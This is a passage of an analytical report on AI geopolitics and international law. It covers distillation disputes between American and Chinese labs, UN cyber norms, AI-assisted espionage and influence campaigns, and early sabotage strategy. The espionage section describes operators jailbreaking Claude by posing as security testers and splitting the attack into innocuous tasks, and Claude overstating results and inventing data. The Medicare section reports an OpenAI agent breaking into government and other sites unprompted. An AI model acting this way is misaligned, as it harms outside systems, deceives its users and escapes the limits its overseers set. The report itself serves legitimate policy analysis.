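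Someone who steals weights gets the whole model, while a distiller gets only the teacher model's answers to particular questions and still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it on. The resulting student model usually has only some of the teacher's skills. Its weights also differ from the teacher's, so comparing the two sets of weights, which can expose a stolen copy, would not expose distillation. Theft is also hard to prove because the teacher's owner sent out every answer itself, usually for payment.

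### The September 2026 advisory

The American government made its fullest accusation on 8 September 2026, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" (a token is a word or part of one) since at least late 2024 from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the main American models. The companies had allegedly used resellers and disguised accounts to evade limits on who may use the models and where.

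The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object that the six companies used it on a large scale, disguised what they were doing and aimed to extract restricted capabilities. They also call distillation the core of the companies' development rather than a supplement to it. They make a much weaker charge against Beijing, writing that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls well short of accusing the government of ordering or paying for the work.

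The advisory specifies what the companies took but gives the public little means of checking it. For DeepSeek, the agencies list 12 American models and nine kinds of skill but provide no logs, account records or explanation of how they know. The passage's only footnote cites DeepSeek's own technical report. Some of the dates are also wrong, or at least badly explained. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

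The US intelligence advisory also calls DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) calls this the sharpest line in the advisory. DeepSeek's report said from the start that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, so the criticism applies more to how others used the number.

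Intelligence agencies often hold evidence they can't publish, and the accusations may well be true. But a foreign government deciding whether to support sanctions would have to take much of the advisory on trust.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic had published more detail in February 2026. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based these attributions on IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

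This is good evidence that someone was collecting answers systematically, and fairly good evidence of who it was. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, lobbies for the chip controls that hold them back, and has not published the underlying data. It measured what left its servers but did not measure how much the other models improved.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much distillation helped a model. If the answers averaged a thousand tokens, 16 million exchanges would produce 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 900 times as many. Yet laboratories use distilled answers late in training, when a few thousand good examples can noticeably change how a model reasons. DeepSeek, whose success started the dispute, accounts for under one per cent of the exchanges Anthropic counted.

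The best evidence that distillation matters is what happened when American companies made it harder. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that new defences had cut the reasoning text outsiders could extract from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The following month, The Business Times reported that Z.AI had missed the planned release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which an unnamed source attributed partly to such safeguards. Z.AI still released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, on 23 November. This suggests that Z.AI gains a good deal from distillation but can work without it.

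Others disagree about how far this applies to Chinese laboratories in general. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports sanctions but concedes that the public record does not yet show how much any particular laboratory relies on distillation.

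### China's replies

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot credited its own architectural changes. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, then said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026).

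China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports that the ministry called the charges baseless in fact and in law and accused Washington of "AI hegemony" and a double standard. The ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that Chinese models had come out at around the same time as the leading American ones. It promised "all necessary measures" against any action that substantially harmed China's interests.

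The ministry went a little further on 9 September, the day after the advisory. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use all over the world, and said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The ministry is right that distillation is common, but the agencies had said so too, and the ministry did not address the fraudulent accounts. Its claim that American companies distil Chinese models is plausible, though it named none. A defence bill in the US Senate would keep the Pentagon from using certain Chinese models or models distilled from them, which makes sense only if somebody is distilling them. But some Chinese laboratories expressly permit distillation in their licences, as DeepSeek does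 for R1, so an American start-up that distils R1 has permission. The stronger charge of hypocrisy is that American laboratories often trained their own models on books and web pages without permission. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) notes that ownership of the data in AI systems is contested.

In private, Chinese officials were less categorical. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, according to an American official quoted by Reuters. They made no concrete commitment.

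### What the United States has done

The United States first acted on 23 April 2026, when Kratsios promised in a White House memorandum to share information with AI companies, help them develop defences and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreigners accountable. The next day, Just Security reports, the State Department sent Beijing a formal message and told its diplomats to warn other governments. The House of Representatives' China committee wanted stronger measures, recommending referring cases to the Justice Department and considering DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List, according to The Edge Singapore.

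Congress is considering two main bills. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) in the House on 15 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 43 votes to none, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Four senators from both parties introduced the *BLADE Act* (2026) in the Senate in August. Both bills would have the Commerce Department identify those responsible and publish their names. The House bill would then let officials decide on listings and sanctions, while the Senate bill would require both unless the president certified that a waiver was in the national interest. Discussing the House bill, Just Security argues that sanctions should be optional so that the president can bargain with them.

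| Tool | What officials must find | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A risk to American security or foreign policy | No known listing for distillation |
| Trade-secret sanctions | Significant theft of trade secrets | No known use for distillation |
| House bill | A "model extraction attack" | Through committee, not law |
| Senate bill | A "model extraction attack" | Introduced, not law |

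Zhou found in mid-October that the government had not listed any Chinese open-model company over distillation, and it appears not to have done so since. The Commerce Department added seven companies in South-East Asia in late November, including the Nvidia customer Megaspeed, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) attributes the listings to the risk that the companies would divert chips. The November rule on remote access to chips may hurt the accused laboratories more than any measure aimed at distillation, because it limits the computing power they need for any kind of training.

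David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has suggested that companies' own defences reduce the need for government action. Bessent has also played down the danger, saying in September, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). A distilled model can still come close enough to the original to take its customers, but his remark is hard to reconcile with the agencies' warning about American technological leadership.

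### Is it theft?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use are contracts that restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models. A customer who breaks such a term may lose the account and owe damages, but breaking a contract isn't theft, and the company still has its model.

American computer-crime law does not clearly fill the gap. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not violated the main federal hacking statute, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. By the same reasoning, an ordinary paying customer who trains a model on Claude's answers has probably not violated the statute either. A company that opens accounts under false names after Anthropic has barred it has a weaker defence and might also be guilty of fraud, though the offence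 would then be the use of a false identity rather than the training.

Trade-secret law protects a laboratory's weights, but distillation does not copy them, and answers sent to customers are hard to call secret. American law also allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it functions. In the laboratories' favor, many of them hide their models' full reasoning, so someone who gets around this to extract it may be taking a real secret. A federal appeals court in Atlanta also ruled in 2020 that a company could misappropriate a trade secret by using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a competitor, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A court could view the collection of 13 million answers from Claude in the same way. No court seems to have decided whether distilling an AI model misappropriates trade secrets.

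Copyright offers even weaker protection against distillation. American law requires a human author, so many AI answers have no copyright, and the laboratories' terms generally pass whatever rights exist to the customer. Copyright also protects the wording of an answer but not the method of solving a problem, which is mostly what the student model learns. A laboratory that sued over training on its answers would be arguing against its own defence of training on other people's books.

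This helps explain the bills in Congress. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, considers existing law on computer fraud and trade secrets probably inadequate for large campaigns with state links. The Senate bill would avoid these difficulties by creating a new category, the model extraction attack. This means extracting a closed model's capabilities without permission, in order to build or improve another model, by bypassing access controls, using false credentials or merely breaking terms that forbid such training. The last criterion is very broad. Any foreigner who carries out such an extraction counts as a "person of concern", so a French start-up that broke the terms could end up on the Entity List beside Chinese military suppliers. The Center for Data Innovation makes a similar objection to the House bill, which also relies heavily on terms of service.

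China's claim that the charge has no legal basis also goes too far. Since October 2025, China's unfair-competition law has barred businesses from using fraud, or evading technical protections, to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. That gives a Chinese court a rule to apply, although Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and might struggle to show harm to competition there.

### Is China responsible?

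Even if the companies broke American law, China has not necessarily broken international law. The companies' conduct would count as China's only if China had instructed, directed, controlled or adopted it. The agencies accuse China of being aware of the conduct, which would not make China responsible for it even if the accusation were true.

China encourages distillation. In January 2026 eight government agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that supports model training, fine-tuning and distillation. But the documents that Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to distil American models, and encouraging a technique is not the same as directing a particular use of it. Z.AI has taken money from funds owned by Chinese cities, but even state ownership does not in itself make a company's acts those of the state.

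The Chinese commerce ministry's statements are weak grounds for arguing that China adopted the companies' conduct as its own. The ministry has defended distillation only in general and has denied the specific charges, and a state can hardly adopt an act that it says never happened. In 1980, by contrast, the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for militants' occupation of the American embassy in Tehran after Iran's leaders had endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it.

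A state's awareness matters more under the duty of due diligence, which forbids a state from knowingly letting its territory be used to harm other states' rights. But it is hard to identify which right of the United States distillation harms. Anthropic's terms of use bind its customers and create no rights for the United States.

The result would probably be similar if a Chinese ministry had done the distilling itself. Asking a model questions coerces nobody, so the rule of non-intervention does not apply. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models* quotes Huizenga describing extraction attacks as "Chinese economic coercion", which misuses the term for the same reason. Under its strict view of sovereignty, France condemns unauthorised entry into a network, and using false accounts might just qualify, but most governments would find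 it odd to call a paid request a violation of territory. World trade law would oblige China to let Anthropic sue over a genuine trade secret in a Chinese court, but it does not clearly forbid China to obtain one. The 2015 pledge against hacking for commercial secrets fits best because it covers a government's "knowing support", but it applies only to theft and isn't binding.

### Sanctions and countermeasures

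The United States can act without first winning these arguments. It may protest, refuse visas or stop buying Chinese software for government offices, because it owes China no duty to do otherwise. China has not joined the WTO's agreement on government purchasing. Such steps are retorsion, which requires no earlier breach by China. Freezing a private company's American assets is probably also retorsion, though China regards sanctions without UN approval as illegal. An Entity List designation is more complicated because it restricts exports of goods. If China challenged it at the WTO, the United States would have to rely on the security exception, as it does for the chip controls.

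China's ministry uses "countermeasures" for retaliation of any kind, so the "resolute countermeasures" it has promised need not meet the legal definition, which requires an earlier American breach. Under a 2021 law against foreign sanctions, China can refuse visas, freeze assets in China and bar its companies from dealing with the people and organisations it targets. Much of that would also be retorsion. If China broke an international obligation, for example by stopping mineral exports, it would need a legal excuse and would probably invoke the same security exception.

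China can do little to retaliate against OpenAI and Anthropic directly because they do not offer their models there. Any serious retaliation would so fall on other American companies, or on chipmakers that need Chinese metals. That may be one reason the United States has threatened sanctions since July without imposing them.

### Possible norms

Governments could leave distillation to private contracts and the laboratories' own defences. That would suit Chinese developers, who risk little more than losing accounts, and start-ups everywhere that want cheap models, but the leading American laboratories would bear the cost. Anthropic acknowledged that its October defences reduced its revenue, took a great deal of engineering and could disrupt legitimate customers, and it warned that distillers would move to less protected services. The agencies want companies to go further and subtly alter their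 answers to suspected distillers, which would also give altered answers to customers flagged by mistake. Even so, the delay at Z.AI suggests that technical defences work faster than sanctions, which nobody has imposed.

Agreed rules on access would require less of governments than a ban on distillation. Each government could require bulk customers to identify themselves honestly, and could act against businesses that sell access through false accounts. Owners of closed models, who for now are mainly American, would gain most. But Alibaba and other Chinese companies also sell access to models whose weights they keep private, and Chinese law already prohibits obtaining data by fraud. Ordinary users in China who reach foreign models through intermediaries would find it harder to do so, even though the Senate bill exempts services that help people use the internet for free expression.

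Rules on distillation should target deception, not every breach of a company's terms. Otherwise, a few laboratories could in effect write international law by changing their terms of use, and could forbid customers anywhere from competing with them.

The most far-reaching option would be a promise by both governments, patterned on the 2015 pledge, not to carry out or support covert distillation of the other country's closed models. The United States would gain more as long as its models lead, so China would probably want something in return, such as easier access to chips or a promise not to list its laboratories. Compliance would also be hard to check. A provider can see suspicious traffic, but it cannot easily show that a government knew of it, and a student model may resemble its teacher because both were trained on the same web pages.

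## AI in cyber operations and influence campaigns

Governments have spied through computer networks and spread covert propaganda for decades, and AI now does part of this work. Three recent incidents test how well the existing rules cover its use. In 2025, hackers used Anthropic's model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. In 2026, OpenAI found Russian and Iranian operators using ChatGPT in influence campaigns. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government website although nobody had told it to. The existing rules include general international law on force, intervention and sovereignty, and eleven UN norms for state conduct in cyberspace.

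### The eleven UN norms

Russia first brought the subject to the General Assembly in 1998, and from 2004 the UN convened small groups of government experts to discuss it. In 2015 a group from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms, and the Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. In 2021 a working group open to every UN member reaffirmed the norms by consensus, and another expert group added guidance on each. In short, states should:

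- cooperate to make networks more stable and secure;
- weigh all the evidence and context before blaming anyone for an incident;
- not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts;
- help each other to prosecute criminal and terrorist uses of networks;
- respect human rights online;
- not damage other states' critical infrastructure;
- protect their own critical infrastructure;
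- answer requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack;
- keep supply chains trustworthy and try to stop malicious tools from spreading;
- encourage people to report software flaws responsibly;
- leave other states' computer emergency teams alone, and not use their own to attack.

Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical, and common examples are healthcare, energy and finance. The norm forbids activity that intentionally damages such systems or stops them from serving the public, but only if the activity is "contrary to its obligations under international law". This makes the norm partly circular, because a state that denies breaking any rule can also deny violating the norm. The norm also doesn't cover hackers who enter a network and wait without damaging it. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had entered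 American power, water and transport networks so that they could disrupt them in a crisis, which China denied.

Under the supply-chain norm, states should prevent "harmful hidden functions" in computer products, which applies directly to AI hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips contained any back door. The norm also covers malicious tools, but this part is hard to apply to AI models because hackers and software owners can use the same model to find the same flaws.

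The 2021 experts said that a state that learns of a harmful act carried out from its territory should take reasonable and feasible steps to end it. They did not expect governments to monitor everything on their networks, and they said a state does not become responsible for an act merely because another state has notified it.

In July 2025 UN members agreed to replace their temporary working groups with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which began work in 2026. The report that set it up noted that AI could help attackers and that AI systems have weaknesses of their own, but it left the eleven norms unchanged. The mechanism has one thematic group for policy problems and another for helping poorer countries build their defences, and neither deals only with AI. By early December 2026 the mechanism did not appear to have agreed on anything specific to AI. It decides by consensus, so any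 large cyber power can block a new norm.

### The espionage campaign using Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of break-ins.

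The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting a network to breaking into it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and preparing a way in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

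That estimate is based on the speed and number of the requests, which are weak evidence of how much the few human decisions mattered. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that outsiders would need to test its account. Anthropic also corrected its public summary, which had given the request rate as thousands per second when it was a few per second.

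For legal purposes, the most serious gap is that Anthropic did not explain why it blames China. "State-sponsored" is also not a legal test, because a government can sponsor a group whose acts are not attributable to it, as the United States did with the contras. Claude did a large share of the work, but that does not affect attribution. Software is not a legal person, so its acts count as those of the people who use it, who in this case picked the targets and authorised the break-ins.

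Even if China did direct the hackers, it probably broke no rule that all states accept, because this was remote spying. France's strict view of sovereignty would cover the campaign, and more easily than if the hackers had only copied data, because in one example Claude also created a hidden account for later access. The campaign coerced nobody, and Anthropic reported no damage to infrastructure. China's 2015 promise not to hack for commercial secrets would apply only if the aim was to give the data to companies. The targets included both technology firms and government agencies, which is consistent with either commercial theft or ordinary spying. Any targeted state could still prosecute the hackers or respond with retorsion.

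The UN norm on territory is also relevant to the United States, because the hackers used an American company's service against organisations in other countries. Nothing suggests that the US government knew about the campaign before Anthropic did. In the ten days after detecting it, Anthropic closed accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, which is roughly what a government should do under the 2021 guidance.

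### The Russian and Iranian influence campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns whose accounts the company had closed. The Russian operators worked mainly in Latin America, where they wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation and, in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia, to influence domestic politics. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research institute that these operators appeared to control through an invented person. The institute hired local people who did real research and apparently did not know whom they were working for.

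AI played a limited part in this operation. The operators used ChatGPT for some forged leaks and audio scripts, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says they mainly used it to write progress reports for an unknown superior. The progress reports helped OpenAI understand the operation.

The best-documented success began in Peru. The operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian outlet reported one such event. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning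 people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, higher than any other it has disrupted. A high rating reflects who repeated a story and does not mean that many people believed it. The operators' own reports are also poor evidence, since they took credit for some events they had not caused.

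The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and pitched the articles to editors. Antoniuk reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of them between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, though follower counts don't measure readership. At least one invented journalist posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos that is open to anyone. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. Across both campaigns, stories placed in established outlets appeared to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write prose authentic enough for legitimate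 outlets to publish, which they would have struggled to do a few years earlier.

OpenAI did not attribute either campaign to a government. It found signs linking the Russian operators to an organisation that reportedly succeeded the influence network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. It thought the Iranian accounts looked like the work of a commercial firm hired by a client nobody has publicly identified.

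### Can deceiving voters be coercion?

A state's choice of government is a matter for that state alone, so foreign deception of its voters breaks the rule of non-intervention if the deception is coercive.

Those who think deception can be coercive argue that a choice is free only if the person choosing is not being tricked. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties similarly lets a state escape a treaty that another state induced it to sign by fraud, because its consent was not genuine. Covert deception may be harder to resist than an open threat, since a government cannot answer a campaign it has not noticed. Germany argued in 2021 that disinformation could amount to wrongful intervention if a state used it to incite violence and unrest that seriously disrupted an election.

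The same Vienna Convention also supplies an argument against treating deception as coercion, because it covers fraud and coercion in separate articles. A voter who has read a forged document can still check it, disbelieve it and vote as they like. State practice also supports this view. The United States secretly funded anti-communist parties in Italy's 1948 election, the Soviet Union planted false stories for decades, and governments mostly answered such campaigns with exposure and expulsions rather than claims of illegal intervention. A ban on foreign falsehoods also raises a political objection, because someone would have to decide what is false, and governments that jail journalists would welcome that power. Most Western states voted against the General Assembly's 1981 declaration that states must refrain from hostile propaganda.

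Governments agree more readily about attacks on the vote itself. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that a cyber operation that manipulated another country's election results would clearly violate the rule of non-intervention, and Britain took a similar view in 2018. The same reasoning can cover some lies. A forged official notice that sends people to the polls on the wrong day stops them from voting, as a locked polling station would, whereas a lie about a candidate influences a vote that people still cast. Drawing the line between these two kinds of lies seems most workable, even though lies about candidates may change more votes.

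Neither of the campaigns that OpenAI described looks like coercion. In Latin America, officials could publicly deny the false claims, and the Iranian articles were mostly opinion about a foreign conflict. Both campaigns fell far short of a flood of convincing forgeries that leaves voters unable to find reliable information, which is conceivable because AI makes deception easier.

The rule of sovereignty may fit the Peruvian hoax better. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* records the view of most of its experts that a state breaches another's sovereignty if it usurps functions that belong to government, even without coercion. Posing as a public authority to direct what schools teach arguably usurps such a function, if the operators' account is true and Russia was behind them. Peru could then take countermeasures against Russia. Without proof of Russia's role, it could still expel diplomats or publicise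 the hoax.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute, it broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data, including non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports a similar reassurance from Anthony Albanese, the prime minister.

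Disclosure was slow. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents that the government released to parliament:

| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the website |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach, after reviewing billions of test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
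| 11 September | Agency staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw in the website |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the breach, including four weeks after it had documented it. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Albanese described the incident at the UN General Assembly and complained about the delay to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later apologised to Australian parliamentarians.

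The breach was not an act of the United States, because OpenAI is a private company and there is no sign that any official instructed or controlled the agent. If an American government agency had been running the same agent, the United States could have been responsible even for an accident, because the International Law Commission's articles do not make intent a general condition of responsibility. Australia would still have had to show that the intrusion broke a rule of international law, most plausibly the rule against violating another state's sovereignty.

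### What the United States owed Australia

A state that did not commit a harmful act may still be responsible for failing to stop it. The leading case on this duty of due diligence is *Corfu Channel*. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania, which watched the strait closely, must have known about them and should have warned the ships. The Court based its ruling on every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. The duty can also cover harm that a private company causes unintentionally. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, Canada had to pay for damage that fumes from a privately owned smelter caused in Washington State.

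Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. Australia, France, Germany and Japan broadly accept that it does. Britain and Israel doubt it, partly because the UN experts put the idea in a voluntary norm, and the United States has not accepted it as binding. The UN norm is also hard to apply to private conduct, because it concerns "internationally wrongful acts", which only states and international organisations can commit. The *Tallinn Manual* avoids this problem by applying the duty to acts that would have been wrongful if the state itself had done them, provided they have serious adverse consequences for the other state.

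Australia's claim is weak on that test, even if the agent was running on American computers. States dispute whether such an intrusion breaches sovereignty, and the consequences were small. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), concluded that the incident's immediate effects mattered less than the gaps in preparation it exposed.

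The claim also requires knowledge, and there is no public sign that any American official knew of the Medicare breach before Australia did. Some officials did know that OpenAI had a wider problem. In July the company had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. On 4 August state attorneys general (2026) demanded records of any earlier unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI agent. Once OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach, a full answer would have had to include it. On 2 September the Office of Representative Casar (2026) called the company's answers about the July incidents insufficient and complained that it had not released its logs. A week later the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) objected that OpenAI had reportedly limited an outside audit to one week of data. OpenAI emailed Services Australia the same day, Washington time.

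Australia could argue that the United States should have known, and the *Tallinn Manual* experts accepted that a state can violate the duty through inexcusable ignorance. But the breach came before the July disclosures and seems to have lasted about an hour. The only earlier warnings were general. OpenAI had published early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways, according to its statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The American government cannot observe the laboratories' tests as Albania could observe its own strait, and the prevailing reading of due diligence does not oblige it to gain that ability.

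The US government could have done more as a matter of policy. Before June, it could have required laboratories to keep the AI agents they were testing away from other people's systems. After July, it could have required OpenAI to list every foreign system its agents had entered, and passed the list on to the governments concerned. Members of Congress requested information by letter, but could not get all of it that way.

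No rule set a deadline for the United States to warn Australia. Under *Corfu Channel*, a duty to warn begins when a state knows of the danger, and the Court stressed that Albania had had time to warn the ships. The flaw in the Medicare website stayed open for weeks after OpenAI documented it, so an American agency that learned of it in August would have had good reason to warn Australia at once. But OpenAI's knowledge does not count as the government's. On the public evidence, the United States had no legal duty to warn Australia before Australia found out for itself, so Australia had no ground for countermeasures against it. A 1986 treaty written after Chernobyl requires states to notify others promptly of nuclear accidents whose releases could cross borders. AI has no such treaty, and it is not settled which incidents governments should report to each other.

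Australia can do more under its own law, since OpenAI does business there. PM&C found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-limited reporting. In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but this created no reporting duty and set no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government also plans a new regulator and will require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026). It expects to legislate in 2027.

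The case for a legal duty to disclose is strong, because voluntary disclosure has worked badly elsewhere too. OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. OpenAI replied, correctly, that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, but it could have told the website's owner about the break-in without one.

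### Plummer's three categories

Morgan Plummer, a former American defence official at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, has proposed that the United States set its own limits on AI in peacetime rivalry. In *Operating AI in the Gray Zone*, Plummer (2025) starts from the philosopher Michael Walzer's argument in *Spheres of Justice* that politics, economics and other parts of life each have their own moral rules, and that injustice follows when people confuse them. He applies this to statecraft, arguing that diplomacy should persuade, information work should respect the truth and people's ability to think for themselves, military action should be necessary and proportionate, and economic dealings should be fair and transparent. In his view, the same AI system moves too easily between these areas, and a model suited to finding enemy ships should not also choose which voters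 to target.

He sorts uses into three categories:

| Category | Examples | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Large-scale deception with deepfakes, invented people or AI-amplified propaganda; interference in democratic processes; surveillance of civilians outside conflict zones | Never allowed |
| Restricted | Predicting an adversary's wartime decisions; enforcing sanctions; automatically detecting disinformation campaigns | Limited scope, auditing and clear attribution |
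| Permitted | Early warning of threats; protecting critical infrastructure; detecting and identifying foreign disinformation | Few limits |

The prohibited category goes well beyond international law, which does not clearly forbid most covert propaganda. It would rule out the Russian and Iranian campaigns. It would also constrain the United States, whose military used fake accounts in 2020 and 2021 to discredit Chinese Covid vaccines in the Philippines, as Reuters reported in 2024.

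Some of the boundaries between Plummer's categories are unclear. Detecting disinformation appears as both a restricted and a permitted use, and he does not explain the distinction. The difference may be that automated detection means reading many private citizens' posts, but that starts to resemble the surveillance of civilians he would prohibit. Sanctions enforcement is a restricted use, yet he also condemns using AI to pressure international firms into complying with a policy, which is much of what enforcing sanctions involves. The term "large-scale" leaves room for small deceptions. Ordinary spying on foreign governments and companies does not appear in any category, so it is unclear where an American version of the Claude campaign would fall. The Medicare breach does not fit either, because the categories cover only intended uses. Plummer says that the lists are not exhaustive and wants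 the National Security Council's staff to work out the details under an executive order.

Such an order would bind only American agencies, and only until a president revoked it. The International Court of Justice held in 1974 that a state can bind itself internationally by a public promise, after France announced an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests. But France's promise created no duty for other nuclear powers. Restraint that the United States presents as its own policy would also do little to create customary law. Plummer defends his proposal as a "strategic wager" that restraint in some areas will bring a lasting advantage.

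Other states might still copy it. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and more than 30 countries have since made the same promise, though Russia and China have not. These tests leave debris that other countries can track, so a broken promise would soon be obvious. A covert influence campaign may run for years before anyone notices it, and even then, as the Russian and Iranian cases show, investigators may be unable to say which government ordered it.

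## Sabotage of a rival's AI projects

A government that cannot match or steal a rival's AI might try to sabotage it. No government is publicly known to have done this in peacetime, but since 2025 strategists have argued about whether governments will, and whether the fear of sabotage could restrain an AI race. The methods they discuss range from covert tampering with data (which may be legal) to missile strikes that would start a war.

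### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predicted a standoff that they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They took the name from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Their subject is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Their argument has four premises:

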